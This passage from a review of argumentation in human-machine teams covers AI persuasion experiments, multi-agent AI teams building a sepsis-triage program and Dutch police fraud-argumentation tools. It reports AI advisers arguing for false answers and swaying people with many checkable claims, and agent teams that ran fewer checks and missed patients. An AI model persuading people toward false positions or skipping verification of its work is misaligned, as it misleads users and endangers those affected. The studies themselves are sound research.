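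The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who returned for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, still lost. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

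The number of checkable claims predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation was nearly unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

In another experiment, AI also changed behaviour, raising donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The effect on opinions had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. But a team usually decides within minutes, so it cannot wait for persuasion to wear off.

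People also resist machines less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Defending a position makes people more convinced of it, so those who did not argue back were easier to persuade. Tomaino and a co-author, Jung, think that participants did not bother to argue because they assumed an AI could not be persuaded.

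Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI was open to persuasion. The same happened when participants had a goal of persuading the AI. This gives designers a reason to make a system contestable and to tell users that it is, even if their objections rarely succeed, because people are more likely to think of an objection if they expect it to count.

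Everyone in these experiments faced a persuader with an assigned aim, which a teammate should not have. But a designer who rewards a machine for getting its recommendations accepted implicitly gives it the same aim. Rago and colleagues' simulations measured whether the two sides ended up agreeing, and such a machine would score highly.

### Agents that check each other's work

A human-machine team may include several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents catch each other's mistakes by arguing. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

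These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and a program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model.

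Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent did, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. An operator could not have predicted how the team would behave from how the single agent behaved, or the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

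The researchers tried several remedies that resemble argument. In one, a reviewer who could demand changes had to approve each programmer's work. In others, the programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. The researchers told some reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, and a group chat helped only some of the teams. The most effective remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

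Critique failed partly because agents in a team checked less. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to find out that it missed patients. Those that did find out were less likely to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task. A language model classified the behaviours from transcripts. All the agents were Claude models, so other teams may differ.

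Dialogue protocols assume that somebody holds the missing fact and has a reason to bring it up. In the stairwell example, robot 3 already had the reading and only needed to be asked, but in the sepsis teams, often nobody had taken the reading. Arguing cannot bring out evidence that no member has gathered, and a member who finds a fault also needs the authority to act on it.

### When arguing helps and when it only persuades

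In the study by Rahman and colleagues, much depended on the speaker in sessions with a single adviser. The adviser argued for the truth in about half of these sessions.

| The adviser argued for | Person's first answer | Sessions | Person right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true answer | right | 135 | 89.6% |
| the true answer | wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| the false answer | right | 140 | 49.3% |
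| the false answer | wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When the adviser was right, its arguments changed three-quarters of people's wrong answers, and when it was wrong, they changed half of people's right answers. People therefore had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, but not much. In the end they were right 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37 percent when it argued for a wrong one.

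These two figures allow a rough estimate of when a debate is more useful than a single adviser. If people respond to an adviser as they did here, and it is right 70 percent of the time, they will also be right about 70 percent of the time, the same as people who heard a debate. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, they will be right 79 percent of the time, which is better than after a debate but worse than if they had simply accepted its answers. If it is right 50 percent of the time, they will be right 61 percent of the time, so a debate is better. Debate is therefore most useful when the team's machine is inaccurate or dishonest, or when the team cannot tell whether it is. People might trust an adviser with a good record more than they did here, which would narrow the gap between 79 and 90 percent.

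An exchange of arguments helps a team when it lets people discover that the machine is wrong. In the second dataset in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, the AI gave one-way advice, and teams gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. An opposing speaker, a discussion of particular points or a chance to look something up can help people catch such errors. If people can only listen, and the machine makes claims faster than they can examine them, the exchange moves them toward whatever position the machine argues for.

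People also need to learn how far to trust the machine's reasons. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis. Human-AI teams tended to do better than the better of the human or the AI alone when people got both explanations from the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and worse when they got explanations without feedback. The finding is tentative because most of the studies gave no feedback and the comparison is between studies, not within one experiment. If it holds, a machine's reasons are most useful to people who have already seen which of its reasons turn out to be good. A fire commander rarely finds out during a fire whether the rejected route would have been safe, so a team would have to get that feedback in training exercises, where the answer is known.

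## Argumentation systems in use and in field projects

In 2017 Atkinson and colleagues wrote that no argumentation system for legal work was in everyday use. In 2019 the Dutch police put one on their website, and the public has used it since. Odekerken and colleagues used its 43 rules to time their tests of stability and relevance. Other projects are aimed at police analysts, intelligence officers and doctors, but most have produced only designs and prototypes.

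### The Dutch police's fraud guide

In the Netherlands, people who have lost money in an online sale can file a criminal complaint on the police website. Medemblik Actueel, a local news site, reported when the guide started that the police received 42,000 such complaints a year, and that about 10,000 of them turned out not to involve an offence once an officer had studied them. In one case, dozens of customers filed complaints against a web shop that sold air conditioners during a heatwave and could not deliver them because its supplier in China had let it down. The shop had not set out to deceive anyone, so this was a breach of contract and the police could do nothing.

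According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, the guide has been in use since September 2019. Odekerken's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) gives more detail on how it works:

1. The complainant agrees to use the guide and describes in her own words what happened.
2. The program searches the text for basic facts, such as whether she paid, and asks her to confirm them.
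3. It applies its rules to seven claims and checks whether any missing answer could still change the status of one of them.
4. If so, it asks the first question that could, in an order that police experts fixed beforehand.
5. When no answer could change anything, it stops and gives advice. She can go on with the complaint or try something else, such as a legal help desk.

A 2020 talk by Odekerken and colleagues gives some simplified rules. A fake tracking code or a fake payment is a reason to think there was a deceptive trick. If the buyer paid, received nothing and was the target of such a trick, that is a reason to conclude fraud. The customers of the air-conditioner shop had paid and received nothing, but nobody had tricked them, so under these rules the program would find no fraud and could report that the trick was missing.

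Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2018) explain in *Argumentation-driven Information Extraction* that, for legal purposes, the police need a reason like "she bought tickets from this person and they never arrived". A program trained on past complaints might instead accept a report with a probability of 0.8 because it contains words like "never" and "tickets". The guide uses word patterns only to help find the facts, and the complainant can correct these facts before the guide uses the rules to reach a conclusion. According to the Algorithm Register, the guide can also explain which legal rules led to a question and why it does not need to ask another.

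The complainant cannot change the guide's conclusion by arguing against it, but she can ignore its advice, and the police process every complaint regardless. This police procedure, not the argument graph, protects people whose case does not fit the rules, like the buyer whose seller was her brother-in-law.

### Whether the guide works

Odekerken reports that hundreds of people have used the guide every day since its launch. According to the 2020 talk, there were 40,000 trade-fraud complaints a year, or about 110 a day, so either complaints have risen since then or many people consult the guide without filing one. It would be a good sign if many people consulted it without filing, since the police wanted fewer complaints about things that are not crimes, but the register does not give the number of people who follow the advice.

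The police also asked TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to study independently whether people could understand and use the guide, because it works only in Dutch and may be hard for people who struggle with language or computers. The police followed TNO's recommendations on wording and design. A usability study can show that people are able to complete the questions, but not that their complaints are better as a result.

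According to the register, complaints are more complete, officers ask fewer follow-up questions, and the time saved often makes up for the extra minutes a complainant spends. It gives no figures for these claims, and neither it nor the launch report, the 2020 talk or Odekerken's chapter compares complaints filed with and without the guide. The register refers to Odekerken's doctoral thesis for proof of correctness, but proving that the algorithm finds the right questions under its rules does not show whether officers have less to ask afterwards.

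The police probably have the data for such a comparison. Researchers developed the guide using past complaints, marked with whether and why the complainant later withdrew them, and officers' follow-up questions, each linked to its complaint. Counting the follow-up questions per complaint with and without the guide would be a start, but it would not be enough, because people choose whether to use the guide and those who do may write clearer complaints anyway. Offering the guide to a random half of complainants for a few months would solve that problem.

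Even then, it would be hard to notice if the guide wrongly told a victim that her case is not fraud and she gave up, because there would be no complaint for an officer to check. A letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, uses the guide as an example of police AI with no appreciable consequences for citizens. That is probably right for most users, since they can file anyway. If so, the one argumentation system in daily public use does a low-stakes job, while researchers such as Vasileiou and colleagues make their strongest claims for argumentation where the stakes are high.

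### An analyst in the loop

The police have a second use for the same methods: helping professional analysts at a national centre check suspicious web shops. Some of these shops are fraudulent and some are just badly run. *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) describes a design that does the routine part of this work and leaves the rest to the analyst.

A program starts from a shop's web address, collects its pages and looks for features. Rules then turn the features into factors, meaning properties that count for or against the shop. If the program detects a trustmark logo but the trustmark company has no record of the shop, there is an argument for the factor "uses a fake trustmark logo". If the analyst checks the site and finds no such logo, that observation defeats the program's, because the rules always rank the analyst's observations above the program's.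 The argument for the factor is then no longer in the grounded extension.

The program classifies a shop by comparing its factors with those of shops that analysts have already classified. It calls a shop fraudulent if it looks at least as bad as an earlier fraudulent one, meaning that it has every bad factor of the earlier shop and no good factor that the earlier shop lacked. Suppose an earlier fraudulent shop used a fake logo and a foreign bank account but had a valid tax number. A new shop with the same two bad factors and no good factors would also be classified as fraudulent. If it also had a valid tax number and a genuine company registration, the program would leave it undecided, because the earlier shop had no such registration. The analyst then decides, and the decision becomes a precedent for later shops.

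Odekerken and Bex give three reasons for not simply training a classifier. First, fraudsters adapt, as the makers of counterfeit shops did when the organisation that runs the .nl domain began detecting their sites, and frequent retraining would need an AI expert. Second, the police have to give reasons when they ask for a site to be taken down. Third, people who supervise a reliable program tend to stop checking it. To counter this, the program lists the checks that could still change its advice. In one example, it advises that a shop is honest, since its company registration exists and its tax number is valid, but adds that the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account. The analyst can find that out only by making a payment.

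This is close to what a contestable system should do, since the analyst can inspect the reasons, correct a feature, add a factor the designers had missed, and see the verdict change. But if an analyst wrongly clears a shop, the program will also clear every later shop that looks at least as good, much as a doctor's edit to the brain tumour graphs affected other patients. The paper reports no results, and in 2023 the tool was still in development. Two other police tools were then proofs of concept, one to help officers choose among more than 600 types of crime and the other to list what an officer should do in a given situation. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken have since extended the comparison with precedents to cases where some facts are unknown, in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*.

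### Writing the rules, with and without a language model

Somebody has to write the rules for all these tools. The police want their own experts to write and update the rules for the to-do list without help from an argumentation specialist. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement* (2026), Scheffers observed five researchers in AI and law, none of them an expert on fraud, who had 75 minutes to build a system that would recognise fraud in posts from a Dutch consumer forum. They wrote simple if-then rules and ranked them, and the software turned these into arguments. Three worked without a language model and two used ChatGPT.

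The pair using ChatGPT started faster and felt less overwhelmed than the other group. But ChatGPT could not derive usable rules from the fraud article in the Dutch criminal code, and the rules it wrote from example posts applied to little beyond those posts. The pair learned from these mistakes and went back to working from the article. With only two small groups, the difference could be due to the participants rather than the software, and a newer model or better prompts might give better results.

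The finished rules, which Scheffers prints in full, show how hard the task is. The group without ChatGPT wrote 14 rules for and against fraud. A tracking code is a reason to think there was no trick, and a wrong tracking code is a stronger reason to think there was one. Stolen information is also a reason to suspect a trick, but it and a tracking code are equally strong. So if a seller uses stolen information and supplies a genuine tracking code, the two arguments block each other and the system reaches no verdict, even if the seller has defrauded people before. The participants probably did not intend this. One of them said that the more rules they had, the more complicated it got.

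The pair's rules have the opposite weakness. They all support a finding of fraud or of one of its elements, and none gives a reason against such a finding. No argument can attack another, so new facts can only add conclusions. The rules therefore work like an ordinary checklist, although the pair built them with an argumentation tool, and they keep the monotonic behaviour that argumentation was supposed to replace.

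Two of the difficulties involved incomplete information and uncertain evidence. The first group had trouble deciding whether an unsupported statement is false or merely unknown. They also wanted numbers, since a deal that is "too good to be true" makes fraud more likely without proving it, and a ranking of rules cannot express that. Drawing the arguments and attacks on paper helped them most, because it gave them something to point at and discuss.

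### Suitable on paper

Ho and colleagues judged argumentation suitable for 10 of the 14 projects in their survey that had conflicting information. The survey is the broadest evidence on where such systems might be useful. To judge suitability, they asked about each project's data, interviewed seven respondents, and then worked out themselves whether the conflicts could be represented as arguments and attacks. One of the ten projects was their own. Six already stored their knowledge in a logical form, which made the translation easy. They left building the systems for future work.

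Any two statements that contradict each other can be written as two arguments that attack each other, so being able to represent a conflict this way is a low bar. A worked example from the project shows how little this may achieve. A user asks when the Dutch statesman Johan Rudolph Thorbecke died. The sources give 10 and 14 October 1860, and the system answers with the 14th. When the user asks why it was not the 10th, the system replies that it has the 14th on record and that a person can have only one date of death. The user then says that the reason is clear. But the same reply would support the 10th equally well, because nothing in it favours one source over the other. Thorbecke in fact died in June 1872, so both dates are wrong.

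A performance test would have measured whether users got more dates right with the system than without it, or at least noticed more often that the sources disagreed. It would also have compared the system with a simpler one that lists both dates and their sources, because a method that suits a task can still do worse than a simpler one. Designers can use the survey to find where argumentation could be tried, but not to estimate how often it would help.

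### Intelligence reports and clinical trials

Intelligence analysts face much the same problem as the commander in the burning building, but with more time and less reliable witnesses. Tecuci (2011) describes their evidence as always incomplete, usually inconclusive and frequently ambiguous. CISpaces, a research prototype that Alice Toniolo, Timothy Norman and colleagues presented in 2015, helps several analysts build competing explanations from such evidence as a graph of arguments. It also records where each piece of information came from and supports requests for reports from the public. The record of sources can show that reports share an origin, which the attacks between arguments alone would not reveal. If two reports of contaminated water both go back to the same villager, they are one piece of evidence, and the second should add no support.

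The developers had expert analysts evaluate CISpaces. Experts are well placed to judge whether a tool fits the way they work, and a tool that doesn't will go unused. Testing whether CISpaces helps analysts reach the right explanation more often would require giving the same cases, with known answers, to analysts with and without the tool. This is hard in a field where the truth may stay unknown for years, though training exercises would do. Tecuci also calls the answers in intelligence analysis necessarily probabilistic, so labelling a conclusion only as "accepted" would give an analyst's readers too little information, as it did the team at the fire door. In *Reasoning in Criminal Intelligence Analysis through an Argumentation Theory-Based Framework*, Groenewald (2023) makes a similar proposal for software that supports police analysts.

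Medicine is a better field for testing these systems, because experts publish their conclusions. *Aggregating evidence about the positive and negative effects of treatments* (Anthony Hunter and Matthew Williams, 2012) describes a method for combining clinical trials that measure different things. Each result becomes an argument that one treatment is better than another, and arguments for opposite claims attack each other. Suppose patients live longer on drug A but have fewer side effects on drug B. The method recommends A to a doctor who ranks survival first and B to one who ranks side effects first. Further arguments attack results that rest on weak evidence. If the survival trial was badly run, its argument is defeated and the method recommends B to both doctors.

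Hunter and Williams compared the method with three published guidelines, which covered 56 items of evidence and 16 treatments. Each time, the method's best treatment was one the guideline recommended. This is more than a demonstration, since the guidelines existed independently of the method, but there were only three cases, and a guideline may recommend several treatments, which makes agreement easier. Because the method agreed with the experts, it also added no new conclusion. Its likely benefit is that a doctor who disagrees can see whether the dispute is about a trial's quality or about how much side effects matter, and can change that part. Like the tests of CAPSULE on simulated cases, the comparison did not test the method on real patients.

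### Why so few systems reach daily use

Nine years after the remark by Atkinson and colleagues, Scheffers still describes argumentation systems as uncommon in legal and forensic practice. The main reason given is that getting knowledge out of experts' heads and into formal rules is slow and difficult, as researchers on legal expert systems found in the 1980s. Odekerken and Bex accept that their web-shop design needs a lot of this work but think it worthwhile, because the rules also supply the explanations. An organisation has to pay for the rules before it sees any benefit, and then keep them up to date.

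Odekerken and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that theory had advanced further than practical applications, and they released free software, PyArg, to make the algorithms easier to try. The Dutch police had advantages that most organisations lack, including a joint laboratory with universities. Even for them, putting ideas from the laboratory into practice is hard enough that Utrecht University's *Data-driven police work* lists a doctoral project on how to do it.

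The fraud guide is also unusually well suited to argumentation. It handles thousands of similar cases under one article of law, the relevant facts fit into 30 questions, and a wrong answer does limited damage. An ordinary decision tree may be enough when there are fewer facts. If nobody can list the facts in advance, a language model is quicker to set up. However, according to the register, the guide needs much less energy and hardware than a language model, which is an advantage in a public service that runs every day.

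Most human-machine teams work in less orderly conditions. The guide deals with one citizen at a time and takes her answers as true, so it copes well with missing information and rarely has to handle witnesses who contradict each other. A fire commander, for example, has several sources that may be wrong, no fixed list of questions and little time. None of these field projects has put an argumentation system into a team like that, and success with fraud complaints would be weak evidence that such a system would work there.
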